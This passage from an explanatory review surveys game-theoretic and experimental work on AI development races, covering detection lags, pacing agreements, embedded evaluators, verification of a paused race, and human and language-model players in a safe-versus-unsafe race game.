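If A stops first, its profits shrink at rate β while B races on, and the hazard continues. At rate ω, B finds out and stops, and from then on A's profits are safe and worth 1/r, or 10 times their level at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

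(1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β).

Setting this equal to the value of racing and solving for ω gives the threshold

ω = rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If detection is slower than this and A expects B to race until it learns of a stop, A does better by racing too. B reasons in the same way, so there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is faster, both developers eventually stop in every equilibrium.

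The threshold in this example is a detection rate of only 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 time units, while a disaster arrives after one time unit on average. B has just a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before the disaster, but A is willing to take that chance because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. Impatience raises the threshold. With r = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, the detection rate has to be at least 0.71, which is an average lag of 1.4 time units.

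When developers are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, an endless race is possible but not inevitable. If each developer is confident that the other will stop at the start, both stop without waiting for proof. But if each expects the other to keep racing and has no quick way to find out that this is wrong, the race may never end.

Even above the threshold, each developer would rather stop second, as in the static race with visible safety. The one that stops later gains some extra profit before it finds out that its rival has stopped, so both may delay stopping. When detection is fast, this extra profit is small and the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the race overshoots its limit by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the detection lag.

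### Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop

So far each developer has known that its rival is rational and would stop if that were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next add the possibility that a rival never stops, whatever it sees, perhaps because it is reckless or doesn't believe in the danger. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, where odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%.

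Two rational developers can still end the race, either by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows or by both stopping at an agreed time. Faster detection helps the first approach but hurts the second.

Consider stopping first. If the rival never stops, this is worth only 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74, instead of the 1.18 from racing, so a developer risks losing 0.44. If the rival is rational, the developer gains the difference between the value of stopping first and 1.18. At odds of 0.09, the gamble pays if

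0.09 × (value of stopping first − 1.18) ≥ 0.44,

so stopping first has to be worth at least 6.02. The formula above gives this value at a detection rate of 1.79, and faster detection raises it further.

When both have agreed to stop at a set time, the temptation is to keep racing and stop only after confirming that the rival has really stopped. A developer that does this saves 0.44 if the rival never stops. If the rival is rational, waiting for confirmation is worth

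(1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α),

compared with 10 for stopping on time. The agreement holds only if

0.09 × (10 − value of waiting) ≥ 0.44,

so waiting must be worth no more than 5.16. It reaches that value at a detection rate of 0.43. Beyond this rate, confirmation comes so quickly that both developers prefer to wait for it, and since neither stops first, it never comes.

| Detection rate | Average lag | Outcome for two rational developers |
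|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.43** | More than 2.3 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| **0.43 to 1.79** | 0.56 to 2.3 | They race forever |
| **Above 1.79** | Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, and racing forever becomes less likely as detection improves |

In the bottom row, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most 39% at a detection rate of 10 and at most 30% if detection is immediate. If the odds are below about 0.05, even immediate detection does not make anyone stop.

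The reversal matters less than these numbers make it seem. In this model, a single developer that never stops makes disaster certain, and at odds of 0.09 both developers are rational in only about 0.7% of races. The other 99.3% end in disaster however good detection is, so better detection can't do much good or harm.

The reversal can also happen when trust is high. If the more impatient developers from before, with r = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, are each 75% sure that the other is rational, an agreement to stop together fails once the detection rate passes 0.78, but stopping first is not worthwhile until the rate reaches 1.16. Both developers are rational in 56% of these races. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do real damage if it made waiting for proof attractive without making it safe to stop first.

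All of this assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the existing technology stayed dangerous after everyone had stopped, only growth in the hazard would restrain developers, because they would face a constant hazard, however severe, whether or not they stopped. The limit on the race would also no longer hold if a developer could start again after stopping. The threat of resuming could keep a dangerous race going or persuade both developers to stop much earlier.

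### Pacing instead of stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second model, lets developers pause and resume whenever they like. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed, g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the front-runner's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold there is a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

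Pacing means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances, so if two developers start at the threshold, they pace by moving at speed g. Racing means moving at speed 1.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold. If both developers pace, each one's profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 with no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but the hazard applies, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

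Both developers prefer pacing here, but that alone doesn't settle what they will do. There are three cases, depending on the hazard.

| Hazard | In this example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| **Between the two limits** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

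The lower limit comes from the case where both developers speed up. Each one's profits then grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and if this exceeds the hazard, racing is worth more than pacing even when the rival races too. The upper limit comes from the case where a front-runner's rival will race whatever the front-runner does. By slowing to the threshold, the front-runner gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, so it slows down only if the hazard is larger than that growth.

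Faster safety research lowers both limits. At g = 0.8, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper limit from 1 to 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. If the hazard rises as developers get further beyond the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one.

In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that starts ahead may have to give up its lead. The front-runner paces while the laggard races to catch up, and then both pace. With a lead of 0.1, the front-runner's expected payoff is 0.370 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.345 from racing. But if the laggard kept racing after catching up, the front-runner's expected payoff from waiting would be only 0.340, so its willingness to slow down depends on what it expects the laggard to do later.

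Whether the front-runner cooperates also depends on the size of its lead. At a hazard of 0.9, a front-runner that is more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race, because waiting takes too long. In the 2013 model a large known lead lets the front-runner be careful, but here it can make the front-runner unwilling to cooperate.

### How long a developer can hide its progress

AI companies know what their internal models can do well before outsiders do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a rival sees a new capability only when the developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Deployment is also when the capability starts to earn profits and create danger.

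Suppose A and B both agree to pace, and each plans to race if it sees the other ahead of the agreed path. If A secretly speeds up, B doesn't notice for a time L and keeps pacing. By the time B responds, A has a lead of L/2, which it keeps because both now move at full speed.

To work out what A gains, we can start from the moment when its extra capability begins to earn money. Until B responds, A's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5, while discounting and the hazard reduce their value at 3.9. The difference is 2.4. After B responds, A's profits grow at only α − β = 1, and the difference rises to 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

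(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.

| Lag (L) | A's lead when B responds | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| **0.25** | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| **0.61** | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing holds if the lag is at most about 0.61 time units. With a longer lag, A gains a large enough lead before B responds to make up for the danger of the race that follows.

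More dangerous technology makes longer lags tolerable, because a cheater is more afraid of the race it would start. The longest tolerable lag is 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.87 at a hazard of 0.95. At a hazard of 1 or more, developers can pace however long the lag is, and below 0.5 they can't pace at any lag.

Capability transparency reduces the risk in this example. Developers can pace forever without danger if they see each other's capability within half a time unit, but an agreement to pace breaks down if they see it only after a full time unit. When both race, there is a 50% chance of disaster within 0.77 time units of crossing the threshold. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure allows pacing but doesn't guarantee it.

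### Why the two capability results differ

In the 2013 model, developers who know each other's capabilities take more risks than developers who know nothing. The new result doesn't contradict this, because "capability" means something different in the two models.

In the 2013 model, capability is fixed, so learning it doesn't help a rival tell whether anyone has kept a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability results from every past decision to go faster or slower. Everyone knows how capable a developer would be by now if it had gone slower as agreed, so a developer that is further ahead must have broken the agreement. Publishing a developer's capability therefore also reveals its choice about safety.

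Developers in the 2013 model each choose only once, so they cannot punish anyone who breaks an agreement. In the newer model, they can respond at any time, and fear of that response keeps them to the agreed pace.

The newer model also has no finish line, so even the developer that is behind keeps earning profits. The danger depends on shared safety knowledge rather than on the winner's own safety level, and that knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the developers do.

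Finally, secrecy means different things in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when developers didn't know even their own capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers know that they start level, and they always know their own progress. The lag hides only a rival's recent progress, so it can't provide the protection that complete ignorance gave in the static race.

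A real report on a rival's capability could have both effects. Suppose B learns that A is slightly ahead of the agreed path. B then has reason to think that A has broken its promise, and also knows that B is a close second. B might be wrong about the promise, because A could have found a better algorithm while keeping its research effort at the agreed level. In the model, capability depends only on chosen speed, so lucky discoveries never start a race by mistake.

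### Embedded evaluators and the 2026 pacing proposals

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), inside AI companies. An evaluator that follows internal research can report on new capabilities before a company deploys them.

AI companies have begun to try this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up, which is close to pacing in the model's sense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on Anthropic's commitment to evaluators when the essay appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the work had begun.

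Evaluators were the first of three steps in Amodei's September plan. In the second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. In the third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The November essay turns these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier.

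In the model, placing evaluators at one company makes it harder for that company to cheat but does not stop its rival from cheating. If A's progress is visible immediately while B's remains hidden for a full time unit, B gets 0.410 by racing and 0.400 by pacing, so the agreement fails. A unilateral commitment like Anthropic's is therefore most useful if it leads other companies to accept evaluators too. Amodei notes that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

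Evaluators could state only whether A has kept to the agreed path, without publishing detailed capability results, just as an inspector can certify only a minimum safety level. This would be enough to deter cheating in the model, because B's response depends only on whether A has kept to that path.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In the model's terms, he believes that g is well above zero. If safety knowledge didn't advance at all, developers could stay safe only by stopping. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

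Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. An equal slowdown would preserve the front-runner's lead, but in the pacing equilibrium the front-runner has to wait while the laggard catches up.

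Fudenberg and Koh find that profit-seeking companies can slow down without government intervention at intermediate hazards, provided that each expects the others to slow down and can soon find out if they don't. But racing is also an equilibrium at those hazards, so companies that are already racing may still need a government or some other outside body to get them to slow down together.

### A response window that shrinks

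Detecting a breach is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this for two countries that agree to pause AI development while they continue safety research. In the main example, the laggard is six months behind. The laggard gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the front-runner, and fewer of these reach it as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a front-runner that had stopped.

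The front-runner has up to 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, and it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore progresses faster, so the time to respond shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, an unanswered secret advance at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A cheater that gets caught in time ends up in the open race. If q is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

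2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

which means that q has to be at least 32%. Reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring as the window shrinks. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, and in the main example the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

| Version of the agreement | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
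| **Both countries carry out equal, verified safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never holds |

Close rivals have more trouble here too. If the laggard had as much computing power as the front-runner but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the original price.

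The exact dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, although the front-runner would still reach the most advanced level of AI first if it restarted on schedule. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive only on average, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example, a country would rather race than wait while its rival advances, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the front-runner would rather let the laggard overtake it than restart, so even perfect detection would deter nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for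 the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

During a two-year pause, the time available to respond to a breach could halve even if the two countries reported the same capabilities every month. Inspectors would therefore have to track computing power as well as capability to know how quickly they needed to detect a secret programme.

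## Repeated races in which players see each other's past safety choices

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers watch for a rival that speeds up or stops. Other models divide the race into rounds and let each player see whether its rival took precautions in the previous round. This work has led to two 2026 studies, one with human players and one with language models.

### Rounds, speed and setbacks

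*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers who each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves a developer forward s steps (s > 1). In each round the developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W steps wins a much larger prize, B. A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and the probability is p/2 if it is unsafe in half the rounds.

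In the main example, c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns 2.4.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always acting safely, always acting unsafely, and one they call conditionally safe, in which a player acts safely in the first round and then copies the rival's choice from the previous round.

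The developers in this model tend to imitate others in their population who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Imitation favours whichever of two strategies earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either.

### When copying a rival helps

In a short race, the prize matters far more than market earnings. If we measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round, two always-safe developers expect 1/2 each. An always-unsafe developer beats a safe one and expects (1 − p)s, while the safe one gets none of the prize. Two always-unsafe developers expect (1 − p)s/2 each. Imitation therefore favours safety if

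1/2 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the setback risk has to be above 78%. Yet the developers would all be better off if they all chose safety at any risk above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads them to a worse outcome. More competitors make this harder to avoid, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. With five developers, the 78% threshold rises to 94%.

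Copying the rival doesn't lower the threshold in a short race. The copier plays safe in the first round and falls behind an unsafe rival. After that it only matches the rival's speed, so it never catches up.

Seeing an unsafe choice can still help if the observer has a stronger response available. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down a rival they have seen act unsafely, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If the punishment is strong enough to bring both to a halt, the threshold for safety falls from 78% to 33%, exactly the point at which everyone is better off safe. But very effective punishment also suppresses fast development when the risk is low enough for speed to benefit everyone. *Voluntary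 safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* avoids this by punishing only developers that broke a promise to be safe.

Copying works much better in a long race, where market earnings matter more than the prize. An always-unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round against an always-safe rival, but it can exploit a copier only once. With the payoffs in the main example, imitation favours always-safe over always-unsafe if the setback risk is above 64%, and it favours copying over always-unsafe if the risk is above 25%.

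The 25% figure is too favourable to copying because a copier facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, but its payoffs include no setback risk. Han and colleagues also consider a setback that destroys both developers' gains. The thresholds are then 74% for always-safe and 50% for copying, so responding to a rival's visible choices still makes safety easier to sustain, but by a smaller margin.

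### Rivals and customers

The model also includes a chance that an unsafe developer is "found out". Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, explain that customers then refuse the developer's product because of safety concerns, so it earns nothing from the market in that round and a safe rival takes the whole market. This chance is separate from safety transparency, because copiers always see what their rival did, even if the chance is zero.

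The risk that customers will find out can deter unsafe development even if no rival reacts to it. In a long race with a 50% chance of exposure per round, imitation favours always-safe over always-unsafe at any setback risk. Always-safe also does better than copying a rival's choices when the chance of exposure is above about 39%, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival gives up the chance to have the market to itself. Exposure makes no difference in a short race, because an exposed developer loses one round's earnings but not the prize.

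A public safety report could influence both customers and rival companies. If customers leave a careless company after reading the report, the company has a reason to be careful even if its rivals never see it. A fall in unsafe development after such a report therefore wouldn't show that rivals had responded to each other.

### The race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this race online for money. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the main example, with no chance of exposure to customers. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player who had made more progress won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

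Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The instructions given to the three groups differed only in this ceiling. Each player could see both players' previous choices and progress.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

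Unsafe play greatly reduces players' expected payoffs at the higher ceilings. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 units each if the ceiling is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%.

After the first round, players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, with a negligible difference between them (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.84). This didn't support the researchers' prediction, registered before the experiment, that players would be safer at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices in the race either.

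With a ceiling of 10%, players chose unsafe 64% of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups, and the difference is just statistically significant. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

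The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 70%. The round payoffs don't explain this, because being unsafe earns an extra 1.4 units whatever the rival does. Players may have been trying to keep up, reciprocating, or guessing what the rival would do next.

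Some of this association may also reflect differences between pairs. In the main analysis, the odds for a player who had just been safe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, they were only 1.3 times as high, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but the effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, each step of lead is instead estimated to raise the odds by nearly a fifth. When the analysis doesn't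 separate players by what they and their rivals had just chosen, it shows no sign that being ahead made players safer.

### Progress as a record of past choices

The two patterns look like responses to the two kinds of transparency. A rival's last choice shows how careful it is, and its progress resembles capability in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability is the sum of past speeds.

In this game, however, progress contains no information beyond the choices themselves. A safe round adds 1 step and an unsafe one adds 1.5, so a player's progress is the number of rounds plus half the number of unsafe choices. A rival that has taken 7 steps in 6 rounds must have chosen the unsafe option exactly twice. All players start level and have the same two speeds, so differences in progress don't reflect any underlying difference in capability.

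This makes the position effect hard to interpret. A player one step behind has made two fewer unsafe choices than its rival. If it now chooses unsafe, it may be worried about losing, or it may be responding to a rival that has chosen unsafe in several rounds.

The experiment also never hid one kind of information while showing the other, so we can't tell whether players would have been more careful without seeing each other's choices, or whether seeing each other's progress made them less careful. The researchers caution that their results are associations, since a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race. They list transparency among the measures that future experiments should test.

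Unlike a disaster in the 2013 model, a setback harms only the player that suffers it. The loser keeps its round earnings and gets no prize whether or not the winner has a setback, so, like a bitter rival, it gains nothing from the winner's caution.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models each play the race against a copy of itself and compared them with the human players. They also trained a statistical model for each population to predict a player's next choice from five facts: the player's last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap in progress, the setback ceiling and the round number. The last two columns of the table give the share of the prediction that came from the rival's last choice and from the gap.

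| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Rival's last choice | Gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 73% to 83% | 34% | 27% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% | 7% | 13% |

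GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its choices were only weakly related to its rival's last choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe much less often, but its choices were related to its rival's last choice about as strongly as people's were. Two populations can therefore be unsafe about equally often and still react very differently to a rival's past choices.

Some of these shares are less informative than they seem. GPT-5-nano was so rarely unsafe that the statistical model did no better than chance at telling its safe and unsafe choices apart. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the 10% ceiling and almost never at 90%. Its rival was a copy that behaved the same way, so the rival's last choice mostly indicated which ceiling applied. Even for humans, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

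The human players also varied more than the language models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into 11 common patterns, and people produced all 11. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment matches neither group well. In its main setting, it predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a ceiling of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

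It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In the models they tested with different personalities, describing the company's executive as very willing rather than very unwilling to take risks raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

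Races with three to five players show the problem with using progress as a stand-in for capability. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was first or tied for first. With a risk-seeking personality, the pattern reversed, to 50% when it was last and 63% when it was first or tied for first. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because players that are often unsafe move faster, so they are more likely to be in the lead.

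### An experiment to separate the two effects

An experiment needs a form of capability that players don't choose in order to separate the effects of capability and safety transparency. The computer could give each player a random base speed of 1, 1.5 or 2 steps per round, and an unsafe choice could add half a step. An unsafe player could keep pace with a safe rival whose base speed was half a step higher, but not a full step higher. Players would know their own speed, and the experimenters would randomly divide the pairs into four groups.

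| | Rival's choices hidden | Rival's choices shown after each round |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's speed hidden** | Comparison group | Safety transparency |
| **Rival's speed shown** | Capability transparency | Both |

Progress would have to stay hidden in all four groups until the race ended. Otherwise, players who knew their rival's speed could work out its choices, and players who saw those choices could work out its speed. Earnings from each round would have to stay hidden too, because a safe player who earns 0.6 instead of 1 knows that the rival was unsafe.

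Players might still infer a rival's speed from its choices, since a fast player can choose safe with less risk of falling behind. The experimenters could measure this by paying players for accurate guesses about their rival's speed. They could also have some people knowingly play against a computer that chose safe or unsafe at random. This would show how people respond to a rival's choice when their own earlier choices could not have influenced it.

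A setback should destroy both players' earnings, as a disaster does in the 2013 model. The loser of a race without a setback could receive a share of the prize, and changing the size of that share would change the level of enmity. The experiment should include both high and low enmity, because the 2013 model's prediction about publishing capabilities can reverse between them. It should also allow a wide enough range of speeds, because the model predicts no effect at high enmity when the range is too narrow, and the experiment could easily miss a real effect.

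The main outcome should be the chance that the winner causes a setback. The overall share of unsafe choices could be misleading, because a loser's unsafe choices do no harm in this race. Another group of players could see their rivals' choices two rounds late, to test how much a delay in detection matters.

The experiment would need about 350 pairs at each level of enmity, roughly twice as many as Fernández Domingos and Han had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations from either kind of transparency. Testing whether publishing capabilities cancels the benefit of visible safety would take about four times that many pairs, if the difference to be detected were also 0.3 standard deviations.

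A cheaper first step would be to keep the existing game and give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of one step. Who started ahead would then not depend on anyone's past choices. If the players who started behind chose unsafely more often in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's choices, this would be direct evidence that being behind makes people less careful.
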